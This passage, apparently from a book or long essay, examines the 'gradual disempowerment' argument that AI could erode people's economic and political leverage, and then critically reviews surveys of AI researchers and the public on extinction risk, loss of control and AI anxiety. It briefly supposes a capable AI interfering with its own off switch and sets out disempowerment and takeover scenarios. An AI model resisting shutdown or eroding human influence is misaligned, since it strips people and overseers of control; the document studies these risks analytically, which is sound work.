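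The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but these institutions also need people. Wages make up around 60% of the American economy's income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of its spending. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because their customers have earned the money to buy it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even dictators a reason to educate their people and keep them reasonably content.

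Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike threatens most of its income, so ministers have to negotiate. If AI later does most of the work and 90% of the revenue comes from a few AI companies, the same strike threatens no more than 10%. Citizens can still vote, but the government has lost one of its main reasons to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen to culture. Ideas that destroy the communities that hold them have tended to die out too. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, a harmful one could survive without human believers. Losses in one area would also make losses in the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. In a mild outcome, people would be comfortable but have little say, while in the worst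 they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

The most detailed objection comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers and receive the income from them. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, it is hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and companies would lose power, since they are few enough to negotiate with each other and could ask their own AI for honest warnings. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power as the likelier result. They put the chance that everybody loses power, even though AI does what people want, at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people want.

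This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no shares would lose control either way. The notes accept that the economic pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe could cause this without anyone plotting to seize power. The notes also object that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. As with Di Nucci's shepherd and dog, people might get more of what they want by delegating, provided they can still tell whether they are getting it.

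*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with help from better AI. Collingridge's dilemma suggests a reply, which is that by the time the loss of influence is plain, the people who want to reverse it may have too little influence left. Still, the CFC case shows that late action can succeed, and this problem should produce early signs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, wages' share of income, roughly stable for a century, should fall a long way before people lose their influence over the state.

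Jedlička complains that scenarios like this one leave out politics and treat people as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Resistance could slow the process, divert it or turn it into open conflict, and countries with different institutions could develop differently. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but doubt that this would be enough. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The writers won because the studios still needed their scripts, and strikes become less effective as employers need the strikers less.

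## What AI researchers and the public say in surveys

People are more likely to resist a slow loss of influence if they see it coming and think they could do something about it. Pollsters have asked the public about both, but they have mostly asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster. By 2016, the two sides of the debate were citing such polls against each other.

### The quarrel over Etzioni's poll

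In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence emailed a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, who are senior AI researchers, on behalf of Oren Etzioni. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it, according to the page *Etzioni 2016 survey* from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that collects forecasts about AI. Of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never".

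Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He argued that 25 years is beyond the foreseeable horizon, so fellows who chose a date more than 25 years away, or "never", did not see a threat.

Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was still worried. They pointed out that people don't ignore climate change even though its worst effects are decades away. They also noted that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, since only a quarter had chosen "never".

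They were right that predicting when advanced AI will arrive is different from judging how dangerous it will be. But the poll they cited was weaker evidence than it sounded. It surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Only 29 had answered, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and "on balance bad" covers many outcomes far milder than extinction.

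Etzioni responded in November, apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump but maintaining that scientists should base statements about AI risk on data. The dispute was about what a distant date implies. The two polls hardly conflicted on the dates themselves, because most respondents to Bostrom's also thought that even human-level AI would probably take more than 25 years.

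### Who gets the questionnaire

Computer scientists had disagreed about the danger for decades by then. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 of them in Britain and the United States. Of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

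Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recall Michie's poll and report their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. The 29 researchers whom Dafoe and Russell cited were one of its four groups. Participants had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the average answers for the two worst:

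| Group | Answered | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That average depends heavily on whom they asked. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. Without those groups, the average estimate falls from 31% to about 20% for a bad or extremely bad outcome, and from 18% to about 7% for an extremely bad one.

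People who think the subject is misguided may also not answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that even drawing up such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 nonrespondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether nonrespondents held different views.

Surveys of self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the typical attendee put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 40 to 60%. The typical AI researcher said 5% on a similar question in 2023. The questions were worded somewhat differently and asked two years apart, but people who choose to attend an evening event about extinction are also unlikely to be typical.

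### Five per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts reduced this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences to take a survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists Dafoe as one of their collaborators. They published their main results in 2018, based on answers from 352 researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an extremely bad effect in the long run, "such as human extinction".

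*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two later rounds, in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants from six leading conferences and journals, and AI Impacts gives its response rate as 15%. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both rounds. In 2023, 38% of participants put the chance at 10% or more. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

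The 5% calls for caution, though many journalists and campaigners have quoted it as if researchers had measured it. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which participants saw an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the 5% did not change. Perhaps participants thought the date made no difference to the danger, but 5% is also a natural answer for something that seems unlikely and that one would not want to rule out.

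Small changes in wording had large effects. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every job. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

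In the most extreme case, reported in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who completed the phrase "1 in ..." and were given some rare events for comparison, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, but they too have little practice estimating the chance of events that have never happened.

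AI researchers are also not trained forecasters. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecasts of when AI would manage particular tasks moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. But for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, the newer forecasts were later than the original ones. People with strong forecasting records, or "superforecasters", have tended to worry less. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, their median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity to extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. It isn't obvious whose estimate deserves more weight, since the forecasters know more about how often alarming predictions fail and the AI experts know more about AI.

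So the 5% is poor evidence of how large the risk is, but much better evidence that researchers don't consider the risk absurd. Etzioni had claimed that few of the people who should know saw a threat, but in three surveys over seven years, at least half of the researchers who answered put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more. That would be more than enough to justify investigating the danger under Huw Price's rule that the worst failures deserve attention even when they are improbable.

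In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked participants about some of the premises behind that danger, including Russell's argument that a very capable system will do precisely what people tell it to, which may not be what they meant. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But of eleven traits that the best AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median participant thought less likely than not. And 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely.

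### What one thing worries you most?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that forecasts of extinction hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. At University College London, they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4%, and alignment and control at 4.0%. They present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety movement's focus on distant and speculative dangers.

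Researchers answered the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, before most of the incidents with AI agents, so their answers are older than the publication date suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, 7,595 of the 99,516 people they invited. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the final data contain 4,260 responses (4.3%). The results may still be accurate, but with so few responses they could be far off if, say, people uninterested in risk were much less likely to take part.

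The same researchers could give both survey results, even though one seems to show that AI researchers fear extinction and the other that they don't. For example, 100 researchers might all see a 5% chance of extinction at some point in the future and be nearly certain that people will use AI to spread lies at the next election. Asked for one worry, 97 of them might name the lies or some other problem they see every day, and 3 might name extinction. The median probability of extinction would still be 5%. Similarly, homeowners pay for fire insurance every year, though few would name fire as their greatest worry because most are thinking about the mortgage.

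Asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of participants in the 2023 survey said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked eleven dangers by how many people felt extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. They point out that "concern" is ambiguous, because people may feel it about something likely or about something terrible.

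The 3.4% also depends on how the researchers at University College London defined their categories. Separate categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), a lack of human oversight (1.9%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding the categories for existential risk and for alignment and control brings the total to 13.9%, which is more than malicious use. The true share is somewhat lower, because a single answer could fall into as many as three categories. O’Donovan and colleagues did combine categories about how people use AI, and found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers more interested in loss of control could have combined the other categories instead and reported a different main finding.

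Their more general finding, that researchers have many different worries and no single one dominates, is more reliable. They also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list. Another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, which suggests that researchers don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

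Researchers' worries also varied with their beliefs about where the technology is going. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. The latter group was much more worried about hype.

### Opinion since 2024

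No later survey repeats the extinction question on the scale of the 2023 survey. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for newer results, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. The next post on the AI Impacts blog, three months later, was about the methodology.

Researchers may have become more worried since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's participants said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, probably of different people, so the figures can't show how far opinion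 has moved.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

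Surveys of published authors partly miss these people. More than three quarters of the respondents in the London survey worked at universities or research organisations. A signed statement can't make up for this, because it doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. Some signatories may also want only the option to slow down.

### What the public expects

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about their own views of AI, which Fast and Horvitz's count of newspaper paragraphs could not measure. The survey presented eight common stories about AI as short statements. Respondents who had heard of AI said whether they knew each story, rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and judged whether it was likely to come true. The percentages for feelings and likelihood count only answers at the three lowest and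 three highest points of the scale.

| AI might ... | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do more of people's everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| make people too reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| strengthen the armed forces with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

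Nearly twice as many people thought the last story was likely as thought it was unlikely. It is the closest of the eight to a runaway scenario, but people might still be able to switch off a computer that had become more powerful than them.

Cave and colleagues also asked whether people felt able to influence how AI develops, and 61.8% said they did not. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them, and some thought technology advances whatever anyone does. About 30% said nobody wanted their opinion ("Who is going to ask me?"), and a similar share said they lacked the expertise. Many thought companies were in charge and others thought the government was, though one person considered governments "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

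It would be surprising if most people had felt otherwise, since hardly anybody can personally influence how airliners or medicines develop. We can't tell whether AI is unusual unless people are also asked about another technology. The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentage. Some said nobody had asked them, and this lack of consultation is real. Winner saw the same problem in the snowmobile case. Others thought no one could ever change a technology's course. The treaty on CFCs shows that they were mistaken, but if enough people believe this, they won't try to change it.

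Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. They found that 82% agreed that robots or AI should be carefully managed. Careful management is hard to oppose, and the statement leaves open who should do it and what they should give up for it. The figure is good evidence that few Americans wanted to leave the technology entirely alone, but it does not show support for any particular law.

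The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about control more directly. In June 2025, 57% of American adults said that they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control. AI experts felt only a little more in control, with 46% saying the same about their own lives in an earlier Pew survey. The question concerns people affected by other people's machines. For example, a job applicant whose application goes through a company's software may have no control in this sense, even if the company has complete control over the software.

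People are also warier of some uses of AI than others. In December 2022, 60% of Americans told Pew that they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose diseases and recommend treatments, a concern that doesn't require any belief about superintelligence.

### Extinction in the opinion polls

Pollsters now regularly ask the public about catastrophic risks from AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

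SmarterArticles finds it puzzling that people can believe this and keep using the technology. One explanation is that answering a pollster has no consequences for them, so they may agree with a frightening statement they have barely thought about. But someone could also sincerely expect a disaster and keep using a chatbot because one person quitting would not prevent it. That would fit what Cave and colleagues heard from people who felt powerless.

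Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Before the poll, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and a senior safety researcher had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that news of this kind makes such answers more common, at least for a while.

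The questions were different, so the rise from 53% a year earlier to 63% may not reflect a change in opinion. A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction would probably not call it "somewhat likely", but might well call it a moderate risk. For the same reason, the public's views may be closer to those of AI researchers than the percentages suggest. However, 17% chose "almost certain", and few researchers give answers that high.

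Support for a pause also depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who want AI to slow down may choose a pause when the alternative is to continue. As reported, neither poll mentioned the drawbacks of a slowdown.

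The most popular idea was a guaranteed off switch for AI, which 86% of respondents supported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a much more capable machine wouldn't interfere with the switch, and support might fall if the question mentioned what people would have to give up to attempt it.

The Politico poll included a result relevant to the complaint that talk of extinction serves the companies. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn about extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This suggests that most people don't dismiss the warnings because of who makes them. The poll can't show whether they should, because that depends on the companies.

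### Anxiety as a score

In 2019 the Taiwanese researchers Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang turned AI anxiety into something psychologists could measure. They wrote statements about AI and asked people how strongly they agreed with each, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements together when the people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. They ended up with 21 statements in four groups, or subscales:

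| Subscale | Statements | What makes the person anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Having to learn how AI products work and how to use them |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking people's jobs, or making people lazy and dependent |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, unspecified problems, AI getting out of control, robots becoming autonomous |
| AI configuration | 3 | Robots that look human |

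Much of this predates AI anxiety. In 1987 three American psychologists published a questionnaire about computers that included a statement about becoming dependent on them and losing one's powers of reasoning. Wang and Wang used an almost identical statement about AI. They wanted to predict whether people would be motivated to learn about the technology, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask whether a manual makes someone nervous.

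The total score makes much less sense as a measure of the fear that Achenbach wrote about. Suppose a retired clerk who dreads new software marks 6 for all eight statements about learning and 2 for the other thirteen, for a total of 74. A researcher who works on the control problem marks 7 for the four statements about misuse and loss of control, 3 for the six about jobs, and 1 for everything else. The researcher's total is 57, even though the researcher worries more about runaway AI. Psychologists can avoid this problem by reporting each subscale separately.

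The third subscale has an unfortunate name, "sociotechnical blindness." Wang and Wang took the term from Johnson and Verdicchio, who used it for the mistake of overlooking the people around an AI system. But a person who fears that AI may be misused is thinking about those people. Calling this fear blindness also classes it as an error before anyone has examined the reasons for it. Another statement in this subscale combines getting out of control with malfunctioning, even though the paper clip machine gets out of control without malfunctioning.

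In 2020 the psychologists Li and Huang proposed dividing AI anxiety differently, into eight kinds, including anxiety about privacy, bias, opaque decisions, artificial consciousness and existential risk. This is closer to the public debate, but a score on such a scale still measures how a person feels rather than how likely a harm is. Someone who is nervous about flying may accept that a crash is extremely unlikely. A high score for existential anxiety is therefore not evidence that the danger is large or small.

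### Feeling in control

People can overestimate or underestimate how much control they have. In 1975 the American psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When a colleague later offered to buy the ticket, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing had not improved their chances of winning.

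Something similar could happen with AI. An official who presses "approve" a hundred times a day without checking anything may feel firmly in control, and would presumably say so in a survey. People may also underestimate their control. The Americans who told Pew that they had little control over AI in their lives may belong to unions, own shares or live in a state whose legislature is about to pass a law on AI. Each of these gives one person little influence, but together they could limit what companies do.

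Surveys are a good way to find out what people believe and want, which governments need to know if society is to have any say over AI, but they can't establish whether anyone could stop a particular system. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can still overrule its diagnostic software has to give them some cases where the software is wrong and count how many they catch, because asking them would only show how confident they are.
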